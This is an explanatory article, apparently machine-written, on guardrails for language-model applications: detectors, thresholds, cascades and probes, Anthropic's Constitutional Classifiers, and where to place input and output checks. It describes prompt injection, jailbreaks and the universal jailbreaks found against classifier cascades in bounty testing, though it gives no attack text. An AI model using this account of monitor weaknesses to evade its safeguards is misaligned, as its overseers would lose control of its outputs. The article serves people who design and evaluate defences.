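# Guardrail architectures for generative AI: default, third-party and bring-your-own checks on prompts and responses

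## What is a guardrail, and where does it stand between a user and a language model?

In generative AI, a guardrail is a check outside the language model that evaluates prompts or responses while an application is running and triggers an action when the text breaks a rule. The action can range from logging the event to replacing the answer with an error message. Companies use guardrails with customer-service chatbots, office assistants and automated agents to catch abusive language, leaked personal data, attempts to manipulate the model, and questions they would rather have a person answer.

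A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation of it, called the response. In a business application, the prompt has several parts. The organisation that runs the application, called the operator, writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "answer only questions about company policy" and which the user normally never sees. The application adds the user's message, often the earlier turns of the conversation, and sometimes passages from company documents. The model receives all of this as one text, and nothing in it reliably separates the operator's instructions from a sentence in a document that merely looks like an instruction.

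Many applications also let the model act. A tool call is output that requests an action from the surrounding software, such as looking up a leave balance or opening a support ticket. The software carries out the request and adds the result, the tool response, to the prompt. A model that works through a task in a series of such calls is an agent. Text can therefore enter or leave the model at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. Microsoft uses these four as the intervention points (places where a check can run) in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. It offers the two tool checks for agents only, as preview features.

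A guardrail uses a detector to check text for violations. The detector may be a fixed pattern, a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories) or another language model. A different program can do the blocking. For example, Google's Model Armor service returns a verdict when it finds a violation in blocking mode, but the service that called it has to block the text, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. If the calling application ignores the verdict, the text gets through.

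### Why operators add a check to a model that already refuses

Most commercial models decline some requests because their developers trained them to. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or have people rank its answers and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) classes the results of this training as internal safeguards and distinguishes them from external safeguards, which monitor or filter the text entering and leaving the model. The paper also points out that developers testing internal safeguards mostly check whether a model refuses a harmful request, and seldom check whether it stops a harmless task, such as translating a passage, when the passage itself is harmful.

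One reason to add an external check is that models differ. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao attributes the differences to developers' philosophies, their tolerance for risk and the regulations they work under. Liao was writing for Cloudflare, which sells such a check, but a check outside the model does let a company apply the same rules to all its models, which is useful if it uses two suppliers or expects to switch.

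An external check is also easier to change than behaviour trained into the language model. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, observed that users cannot easily alter trained behaviour at run time. With a guardrail, the operator can edit a word list or a category setting without changing the language model. The guardrail's detector may still need retraining, however. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the written policy but infers it from thousands of labelled examples, so a new policy means training the classifier again. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models avoid this by reading the policy along with each text.

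A model's refusal is recorded only as a sentence in a transcript, which nobody may ever read. A guardrail can log which category the detector found and in which request, so an auditor can count the entries. Cloudflare also attaches an identifier that links each safety evaluation to the original exchange.

External checks can also survive changes to the model. Further training (fine-tuning) may accidentally damage a model's trained refusals, and a hostile operator may use it to remove them deliberately. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that fine-tuning removes enforcement mechanisms inside the model, while controls on the platform around it can persist.

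Rebedea and colleagues tested how much a second layer of checks adds, using equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo alone blocked 93% of the harmful prompts. Adding one check on the prompt and another on the response raised that to nearly 99%, but also blocked 2% of the helpful requests. The model is long out of date, and the researchers had picked the prompts with the highest harm scores in their source, which were probably among the easier ones to recognise. They advised against relying on their toolkit alone for safety. Most external classifiers also work from a fixed list of categories and a limited number of labelled examples, and *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) lists nuanced harm, multilingual content and implicit bias as areas where their coverage can fall short.

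### One request through an HR assistant

Suppose an employee types into the company's HR assistant, "My number is 555-0142. How much parental leave do I have left?" The message's route, as described here, follows the documentation of ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use to handle IT and HR requests. ServiceNow calls its guardrail product Now Assist Guardian, though the more recent *Use AI Guardian features in AI Admin Center* uses the name AI Guardian.

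Software first masks personal data. It replaces the telephone number with a placeholder before the prompt goes to the model, and restores the number after the response comes back. ServiceNow's *Exploring Data Privacy for Now Assist* warns that this masking relies on regular expressions, which are fixed patterns of characters, and ignores context. A remark about a colleague's illness would still reach the model because, unlike a telephone number, it has no recognisable pattern.

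The input check can stop a request, divert it or just record it. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* describes a detector for prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model ignore its operator's instructions. It also describes a filter that searches messages by meaning for topics the company wants to keep away from the assistant. ServiceNow's *Configure sensitivity detection for Now Assist for HRSD* lists harassment complaints, discrimination allegations and workplace violence as examples. If the employee had written about a bullying manager, the assistant could have transferred the conversation to a live agent or offered to open an HR case. The employee can override the filter by choosing "Proceed, not sensitive". The question about leave triggers neither check and goes on to the model.

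The model writes an answer, perhaps after a tool call to the leave records, and the output check examines it before the employee sees it. For the functions that support it, ServiceNow checks both the input and the answer for offensive content. By default, it only logs what the detector finds. If the company has switched on blocking, a standard error message replaces any answer the detector flags. Otherwise, the employee sees the answer with their own details restored.

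Other products can do more at the output stage. On Amazon Bedrock, the AI platform of Amazon's cloud company AWS, a guardrail that flags the input returns a message the customer wrote in advance, and Bedrock discards the model's run. If the guardrail flags the response, it can replace the whole text or mask only the sensitive details. A response that passes reaches the application unchanged, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

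The detector may receive much less of the exchange than the model does. Model Armor inspects each prompt and response separately and keeps no history of the conversation, so a forbidden request is harder to catch when it is spread over several innocent-looking messages. AWS lets customers mark the user's own words so that the guardrail evaluates only those and skips the system prompt, search results and earlier turns.

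### Where the guardrail comes from

ServiceNow's *Configuring a Guardrail Service Provider* describes three kinds of guardrail that an organisation can choose. A default guardrail is the one the platform supplies and applies unless the customer changes it. A third-party guardrail is a safety service that another company runs and the platform calls over the network; ServiceNow supports those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A bring-your-own guardrail is a program that the customer controls. The platform sends prompts and responses to the program's endpoint, the network address where it receives requests, and the program returns a judgement based on whatever rules the customer chooses. Only one provider can be active at a time on ServiceNow, according to its *Setup a Guardrail Service Provider*.

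The labels "default", "third-party" and "bring-your-own" indicate who runs the check and for whom, but little about the technology. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety supplies the classifiers for the guardrails in Foundry, where models have a guardrail by default. For a ServiceNow customer who connects to it, Microsoft's service is a third-party guardrail. A customer who wants a bring-your-own guardrail doesn't have to build a detector, since several guard models (language models or smaller neural networks trained to judge whether text breaks a safety policy) are free to download.

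An AI gateway is a proxy that receives requests from applications and forwards them to whichever language model provider the company uses. Because all traffic passes through the gateway, a company can set up a guardrail there once instead of building one into every application. In Liao's example, a user asks an OpenAI model how to steal company data undetected. The gateway passes the prompt to a guard model, which classifies it under non-violent crime, and the user gets a notice that the security configuration has blocked the prompt. OpenAI never receives the request, so the company pays OpenAI nothing for it.

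### What guardrails look for

Harmful content is the oldest and most common target for guardrails. The categories vary by supplier but usually include hate, sexual material, violence and self-harm. Prompt injection comes next. The user may type it, or it may sit in a web page, file or tool response that the application feeds to the model. A jailbreak is a related attack that tries to get past the model's own safety training. Personal data needs different treatment, because it often makes sense to mask the sensitive part, such as a card number, and let the rest of the message through.

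Barred topics are harmless in themselves but unwelcome in a particular application. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a bank that wants to avoid illegal investment advice. A company can use the same feature to stop its support bot from discussing competitors. The last common target is unsupported claims. The detector compares a response with the source documents that the application retrieved and flags statements they do not support. It cannot check a prompt alone because there is no response yet to compare.

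### Threshold, recall and false alarms

Many detectors return a score or severity level for a suspected violation, and someone has to set the threshold at which it triggers the guardrail's action. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for instance, gives each category a score between 0 and 1. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also affects more innocent users.

Two figures describe the result. Recall is the share of violating texts that the detector flags; the rest are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Take an invented day on which 1,000 messages pass through an assistant and 50 of them break the rules:

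| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating messages | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless messages | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The detector flags 40 of the 50 violating messages, a recall of 80%, and 19 of the 950 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 2%. Almost a third of the 59 flagged messages are harmless, because harmless messages are so much more common. If the operator lowers the threshold and the detector flags 45 of the violating messages and 57 of the harmless ones, recall rises to 90%, the false-positive rate rises to 6%, and more than half of all flags are false alarms. Google therefore discourages its most sensitive setting for general content categories and suggests it, with caution, for cases such as prompt injection, where a miss may do more harm than a wrongly blocked message.

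### From moderation endpoint to gateway

The first guardrails borrowed from the automated moderation of online comments, which is older than chatbots. In August 2022, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced a free OpenAI endpoint in *New and improved content moderation tooling*. It checked text for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm, but covered only text generated through OpenAI's own service. Two open tools followed in 2023. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails let developers write rules for a conversation in a small modelling language and enforced them from a proxy between user and model. Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model, in December. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) criticised existing moderation services, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, for enforcing fixed policies and not distinguishing what a user asks from what a model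 answers. In their example, asking how to buy a tiger in America is harmless, but an answer that recommends stealing one from a zoo is not. Llama Guard judged prompts and responses as separate tasks, took its list of categories as part of its input, and was free to download.

Cloud companies then made such checks a standard part of their AI platforms, and gateways applied them to models from different suppliers. Cloudflare built its gateway's guardrails on a later version of Llama Guard. In November 2026, Microsoft released its Azure AI Gateway as a standalone service for governing access to models and tools (InfoQ, *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service*, 2026). By early December, Amazon's platform for agents, Bedrock AgentCore, also accepted guardrails from outside companies. The security firm Check Point had connected its own (Gibson, *Check Point announces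 integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026).

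## How does a detector decide that a text breaks a rule?

The five kinds of detector in use differ mainly in how much of a text's meaning they can use and how much computing each check needs.

| Detector | Input | Output | Cost of a check | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list or pattern | The text | Match or no match | Almost nothing | Card numbers, banned words and other fixed forms |
| Small encoder classifier | The text, sometimes with category names | A score for each category | One pass through a small network, often tens of milliseconds | Heavy traffic and stable categories |
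| Generative guard model | The text and a list of categories | A short written verdict | Roughly a tenth to half a second | Conversations judged against a standard list of harms |
| Model that reads a policy | The text and the operator's written policy | A verdict, with reasons if wanted | The highest, because the model writes out its reasoning | New or unusual rules and borderline cases |
| Probe | The protected model's internal activations | A score at every word or part of a word | Almost nothing once the model is running | Providers that screen all traffic for a few serious harms |

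### Patterns and small classifiers

A word list or pattern always gives the same result for the same text, and anyone can look up why it flagged something. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such rules handle clear-cut cases well but struggle with satire, coded language and subtle policy boundaries. For example, a ban on the word "kill" blocks a technician who asks how to kill a frozen process but misses a politely worded threat that avoids the word.

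A classifier can take context into account because it learns from labelled examples. Many small classifiers are encoders, which take in the whole text at once, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and relate every token to every other. A final layer turns the result into scores. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes LeanGuard, an encoder trained with 395 million parameters (the numbers a network learns). In one pass over at most 512 tokens, it predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused.

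LeanGuard has a fixed set of outputs. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) loosens that restriction by putting the names and descriptions of the categories into the input, ahead of the text. Its 0.3-billion-parameter encoder scores all the categories in one pass. An operator can pick and combine the tasks the model has learned, which include detecting 14 kinds of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak. The researchers left the question of how well it handles other category lists to future work.

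Researchers usually grade detectors by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really break the rule:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the hypothetical day in the previous section, precision was 40/59, or 68%, and recall was 80%, which gives an F1 of 73 out of 100. Studies average F1 over different test sets and in different ways, so scores from different papers can't be compared.

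GLiGuard averaged 87.7 on prompts and 82.7 on responses. The best averages among six guard models with 7 to 27 billion parameters were 89.4 on prompts and 84.1 on responses, each from a different model. GLiGuard took 26 to 73 milliseconds per text, depending on length, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took more than 420. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the rule for combining GLiGuard's outputs by its score on these same benchmarks, which slightly inflates the averages. The safety output alone averaged 87.0 on prompts.

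### Language models as detectors

A generative guard model, such as Llama Guard, produces its verdict one token at a time. Each token needs another pass through the network, so the length of the answer largely determines the delay. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports 111 milliseconds per check for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which produces fewer than four tokens on average.

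A written verdict doesn't come with a score, but software can compute one from the probability that the model gave to the word "unsafe". Asking the model how confident it is works much less well. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared the two methods on the language model QwQ-32B, with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless texts. With reasoning switched off, the word probabilities caught an average of 31% of harmful texts, and the stated confidence caught 10%. On five of the nine test sets, the stated confidence caught none.

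OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy-reading model from the previous section, comes in versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters. The operator's policy contains instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and a few borderline examples. A company's policy could flag requests for a colleague's salary but allow questions about pay bands. The model can return a bare 0 or 1, or name the rule and explain the decision. OpenAI suggests a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, though the model can work with about 10,000, and warns that checking several policies at once lowers accuracy slightly. One of OpenAI's sample outputs includes a confidence field. Given what Chegini and colleagues found, an operator should test such a field before setting a threshold on it.

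OpenAI recommends the approach for new or changing harms, for subtle subject areas and for cases with too few examples to train a classifier. It says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's own launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company first runs small classifiers that catch nearly all relevant content, then applies the reasoning only to what they flag.

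### Probes inside the protected model

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The protected model computes them anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. When a probe averages over all tokens, one harmful passage in a long document hardly changes the score, so the team tried designs that pick out the highest-scoring tokens or stretches of text. The probes did little against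 attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent probe that outperformed a language model reading the text. The probe, built at the AI company Reflection AI, has about 350,000 parameters. Unlike a probe that scores each token separately, it carries a running summary of the conversation from one token to the next. In records of agents at work, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The researchers had set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless records in a validation set. The probe slowed the model's output by only 0.6%, though it ran on an extra graphics processor. The comparison favored the probe because its training labels came from the same automatic procedure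 as the test labels.

Only someone with access to a model's activations can use a probe. The provider of a closed model has that access, as does a company that hosts an open model itself, but a customer who only sends prompts to someone else's model does not. A probe also needs retraining when the model changes, because it was trained on the activations of one particular model.

### Should a guard reason before its verdict?

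A generative guard can write out an argument before it decides. GuardReasoner, a family of models from 2025, does this and scored higher on standard benchmarks than guards that answer directly. Its 8-billion-parameter version writes about 289 tokens per check, which took 4.4 seconds in Sai and colleagues' test. In 2026, researchers disagreed over whether writing the argument first improves the verdict.

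Sai and colleagues wanted a guard model that reasons without writing out its reasoning. They first trained their model, CoLaGuard, to write rationales, then replaced the written steps one by one with latent steps, in which the model's internal state becomes its next input and it outputs no words. With six latent steps, the 8-billion-parameter version took 342 milliseconds and scored 83.78, against 83.77 for GuardReasoner and 75.55 for Llama Guard 3. The researchers took the gap with Llama Guard 3 as evidence that reasoning makes a guard more accurate, but Llama Guard 3 also had different training data, which could account for some or all of the gap. Removing the latent steps from the finished CoLaGuard lowered its score to 80.92, but this is also weak evidence, because the model had been trained to depend on them.

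Na trained a language model of 1.24 billion parameters with and without written reasoning, using the same 127,465 examples and schedule each time. The model scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. On a smaller model of another type, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97. LeanGuard, which cannot generate text, reached 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard. LeanGuard's encoder is a newer design, so its result shows only that a small classifier can be good enough. GLiGuard's scores also suggest this.

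Na also tested whether the written argument affects the verdict. When the reasoning guard wrote several arguments about the same text, the majority verdict differed from the original on only about 5% of texts. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) repeated the experiment with a guard for both images and text, and two arguments about the same text led to different verdicts in 2.5% of cases. In both studies, the verdict seems to have been fixed before the guard started writing.

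Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning raised overall accuracy, which conflicts with Na's result. But when they allowed only 1% false positives, their fine-tuned safety model caught 40.0% of violations without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. In one example, the model rated a harmless text 9% likely to be unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. Once false alarms score as high as real violations, no threshold can separate them. Na found a similar gap at the same false-positive rate, with 44.8% for LeanGuard and 10.1% for the reasoning guard. For an operator that must avoid blocking many innocent users, this gap matters more than a point or two of F1.

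Reasoning can still be useful as an explanation. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that a reasoning guard should be judged by whether its rationale follows from the written policy and its verdict from the rationale, rather than by its accuracy. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, which can provide an explanation with less computation. LR-Guard uses 32 latent positions, all processed in a single pass, to weigh a harmless reading of a prompt against a harmful one. It runs 19.4 times faster than the reasoning model it was trained from and can write out an argument on request. But it writes the argument after reaching the verdict, so the text may not reflect the real cause of the decision. Its accuracy doesn't settle the dispute either. On the WildGuardMix test set, LR-Guard scored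 88.87 and that reasoning model 89.10, while WildGuard, an older guard without a reasoning stage, scored 88.9.

For fixed categories, the evidence favours a single pass, although Na's strictest comparison covers only small models. We can infer little from it about gpt-oss-safeguard, which is meant to apply policies it has never seen. Na also expects reasoning to help where rules have several steps or depend on one another, and the usual benchmarks contain few such rules.

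### The arithmetic of combining detectors

An operator with two detectors can flag a text if either one flags it, or only if both do. The "either" rule raises recall and false positives, and the "both" rule lowers them. The size of these changes depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes.

Suppose each detector misses 20% of violations and flags 2% of harmless texts. If their errors are independent, a miss by one says nothing about whether the other will miss too. Under the "either" rule, the pair then misses only what both miss: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. If both detectors fail on exactly the same texts, the pair still misses 20%, and the second detector has added nothing. On the invented day with 50 violating and 950 harmless messages, the results would be:

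| Rule | Violations flagged (of 50) | Harmless messages flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 40 | 19 |
| Either flags, independent errors | 48 | 38 |
| Both flag, independent errors | 32 | Fewer than 1 |
| Either rule, identical errors | 40 | 19 |

Real pairs usually fall in between, because a text that is hard for one detector tends to be hard for the other. If the first detector misses 20% of violations and the second misses half of those, the pair misses 10%. Two products trained on similar data may therefore give much less protection than an operator would expect from their separate miss rates. The operator can check by running both on the same labelled texts and counting the violations that both miss.

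Zaratiana and colleagues tested the "either" rule in GLiGuard by comparing the model's general safety verdict alone with a rule that also flagged a prompt if the model assigned it any harm category. The combined rule raised F1 from 93.4 to 97.7 on a set of plainly unsafe prompts, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation set, where it caused more false alarms on borderline texts. Adding the jailbreak categories as a third trigger lowered F1 on OpenAI's set further, to 66.9.

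A detector can also average the two scores and apply one threshold to the result. Chegini and colleagues did this with the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of QwQ-32B on a test of unsupported claims about Covid research. At a 1% false positive rate, recall was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% for the average of the two.

A cascade combines detectors mainly to save money. A cheap detector checks every text, and a more expensive one checks only those the first flags. If the second detector's result is final, the cascade follows the "both" rule, and it misses every violation that the first detector misses. Operators therefore set the first threshold low. For example, the first detector might catch 98% of violations and flag 10% of harmless texts, while the second catches 80% and flags 2%. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 78.4% of violations and flags 0.2%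 of harmless texts, and the expensive detector processes little more than a tenth of the traffic.

Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The system passed prompts that scored below the lower one, flagged those that scored above the upper one, and sent the rest, about 8%, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars on that comparison were wide.

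### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has combined most of these techniques to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to restrict. For example, it allows an explanation of household chemicals but restricts advice on acquiring controlled ones. A language model generated examples for each entry, and the team added paraphrases, translations and harmless conversations. They trained two classifiers on this material, one for prompts and one for responses. They can change the policy by editing the list and generating new examples.

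The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One had seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the response.

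The prototype was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of prompts from the earlier attacks, about 14% succeeded against the model's own safety training, 2% once the prompt classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

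*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described three changes. The first replaced two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier that judged the response together with its prompt, because a response may look innocent by itself but harmful next to the question it answers. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two it replaced.

The second change was a cascade, in which a smaller classifier screened all traffic and passed roughly 10% to a larger one. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per check. If a check by the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, though much of that saving came from a more efficient large classifier, which by itself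 cut compute threefold.

The third change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. For each token *t*, the probe multiplies the activations *a*(*t*) by learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*:

*z*(*t*) = *w* · *a*(*t*) + *b*

A standard function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), turns this score into a probability between 0 and 1. A single odd token could trigger a false alarm, so in training the team averaged the scores of the last *M* tokens, with *M* = 16:

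*z̄*(*t*) = [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − *M* + 1)] / *M*

In an invented example with *M* = 4, the scores are −3, −3, 5 and −3. The third token alone would give a probability of 99%, but the average score is −1, which gives 27%. Scores of 2, 3, 5 and 2 average 3 and give 95%, because all four are positive. In deployment, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then has to store only one number.

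Training was also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. The team therefore gave each token a weight proportional to e^(*z̄*(*t*)/τ), where the constant τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. A low score on a harmless opening then adds almost nothing to the probe's training loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

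In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The probe and the larger classifier worked well together in tests partly because their scores agreed less closely than those of the small and larger classifiers, so the probe and the larger classifier had fewer mistakes in common.

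| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic reports that the final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four systems. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the separate classifiers.

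The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05%, measured on a month of traffic, with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But the earlier figure came from different classifiers with a different constitution, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations. In the newer paper's comparison, the separate classifiers refused 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

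The security figures are based on very few vulnerabilities. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of the eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testing found one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the two-stage cascade's discovery rate, that many attempts would have found one or two, so the result doesn't show that the probe made the system safer. It does suggest that the large saving came without an obvious loss of security.

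Participants in the bounty programme found four universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers, one against the exchange classifier and none against either cascade. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. But according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. So even when a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreaks, a skilled and well-equipped attacker may still find one.

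## Should the check come before the model, after it, or both?

An input check can stop a request before the model runs, but it can't take the model's response into account. An output check is applied to the text the user would read, though by then the operator has paid to generate it and the user has waited for it.

The position of the check matters most for questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used a detector called Jev, which returns the probability that a text is harmful, and set the blocking threshold at 0.5. The question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so the input check blocked it, although the model's answer scored only 0.03. Output checks make such mistakes too. A question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88, and its answer scored 0.80. The output check also received the answer without the question.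 Some harmful answers look innocent on their own, so Anthropic's exchange classifier judges a reply together with its prompt.

Some violations appear only in the input, such as a user's jailbreak attempt, and others only in the output, such as unsupported claims. An input check may cover less than the whole prompt. In chat requests, Foundry checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft says Foundry checks retrieved text for hidden instructions only if the application has tagged it as a document.

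An input check saves the full cost of generation only if it finishes before the model starts. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, input checks run alongside the model by default to reduce delay. By the time a check finds a violation, the model may have already used tokens or even run tools. Developers can instead make the model wait for the check to finish. TrueFoundry's AI gateway cancels the model's run when a parallel input check fails, but a failed output check saves no generation costs because the model has already produced its response.

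### Comparing the positions on the same conversations

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, July 2026) compared these positions on two sets of conversations. The team, from Microsoft and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, built the main set from 1,250 English prompts that trained annotators had written about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. The team sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with no system prompt or external filter. Annotators then rated every prompt and response as safe, low, medium or high in each category, and the team counted medium and above as harmful. The guardrail was Azure AI Content Safety, with its threshold also at medium.

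The second set contained 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-5 wrote new responses, and a publicly available classifier based on the language model T5 did the filtering. Here, language models judged whether the responses were harmful and whether they were relevant.

The study scores what the user finally receives:

Usefulness = harmless, relevant responses shown ÷ all conversations

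Harmful Exposure = harmful responses shown ÷ all conversations

A refusal by the model can be useful if it refers to what the user asked, but a blocked conversation never is, and neither is a stock "I can't assist with that".

| Set | Position of the check | Usefulness (95% interval) | Harmful Exposure | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | None | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% |
| Main | Input only | 47.84% (45.08–50.61) | 1.28% | 49.76% |
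| Main | Response only | 85.68% (83.63–87.51) | 2.40% | 9.60% |
| Main | Both | 45.84% (43.09–48.61) | 0.96% | 52.08% |
| Main | Response, then rewrite | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% |
| ToxicChat | None | 95.79% | 1.33% | 0% |
| ToxicChat | Input only | 84.31% (83.34–85.24) | 0.28% | 12.84% |
| ToxicChat | Response only | 92.55% (91.84–93.21) | 0.62% | 4.07% |
| ToxicChat | Both | 83.20% (82.20–84.15) | 0.19% | 14.04% |
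| ToxicChat | Response, then rewrite | 95.99% | 0.62% | 0.50% |

Checking only the response preserved more useful answers than checking only the input, by 37.84 percentage points on the main set (95% interval 34.96 to 40.80) and 8.24 points on ToxicChat (7.43 to 9.09). Checking both let through the fewest harmful responses. On the main set, adding an input check to the response check stopped 18 more harmful responses but lost 498 useful ones, or about 28 for each harmful response stopped. On ToxicChat, the ratio was about 22 to 1.

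The input check did so badly because the models, on their own, gave harmless answers to 581 of the 618 harmful prompts in the main set. Even a perfect detector of harmful prompts would have blocked 618 conversations to prevent 37 harmful answers. It would also have missed nine harmful answers to harmless prompts. One of those prompts stated only that the thumbscrew was an early modern instrument of torture, and GPT-4 replied by describing how the device crushes fingers and breaks bones.

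The output check was not very accurate either. It flagged 120 responses on the main set, and the counts imply that 16 were harmful and 104 were harmless and relevant. It missed the other 30 harmful responses, for a recall of 35%. The input check prevented more of the harmful responses but blocked half of all conversations. Hu and colleagues point out that both filters mainly suit short texts that resemble prompts, so a detector built for long answers might do better after the model.

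They advise setting a ceiling on Harmful Exposure first, then choosing the most useful position that stays within it. On the main set, that is the output check if the ceiling is 2.40% or higher, the input check if it is between 1.28% and 2.40%, and both checks together if it is between 0.96% and 1.28%. None of the three stays within a ceiling below 0.96%. These boundaries are imprecise because they are based on few harmful responses. For example, the 95% interval for the output check's 2.40% runs from 1.69% to 3.41%.

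The output check stayed the most useful of the three positions when the team set the threshold to low or high. The ranking on ToxicChat also held when the team left out the 2,801 prompts that came from the T5 filter's training data.

Real traffic contains much less harm than these sets, so the placement of the check affects far fewer people. The team replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of production traffic. Switching from both checks to the output check alone lowered the share of blocked conversations from 0.1489% to 0.1143%, or about 52 fewer blocks. It also produced about two more harmful responses, according to the automatic labels. Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations to verify those labels.

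The study covers only single exchanges, so we can't infer much about harm that builds up over several turns. About half the prompts in the main set are harmful by design, and all are in English. Microsoft supplied the filter and part of the team for the main experiment. The ToxicChat result is useful support because it uses different prompts and a different filter. However, its models also came from OpenAI, and its automatic judge of harm had been validated only on prompts, not on responses.

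### When the model refuses less

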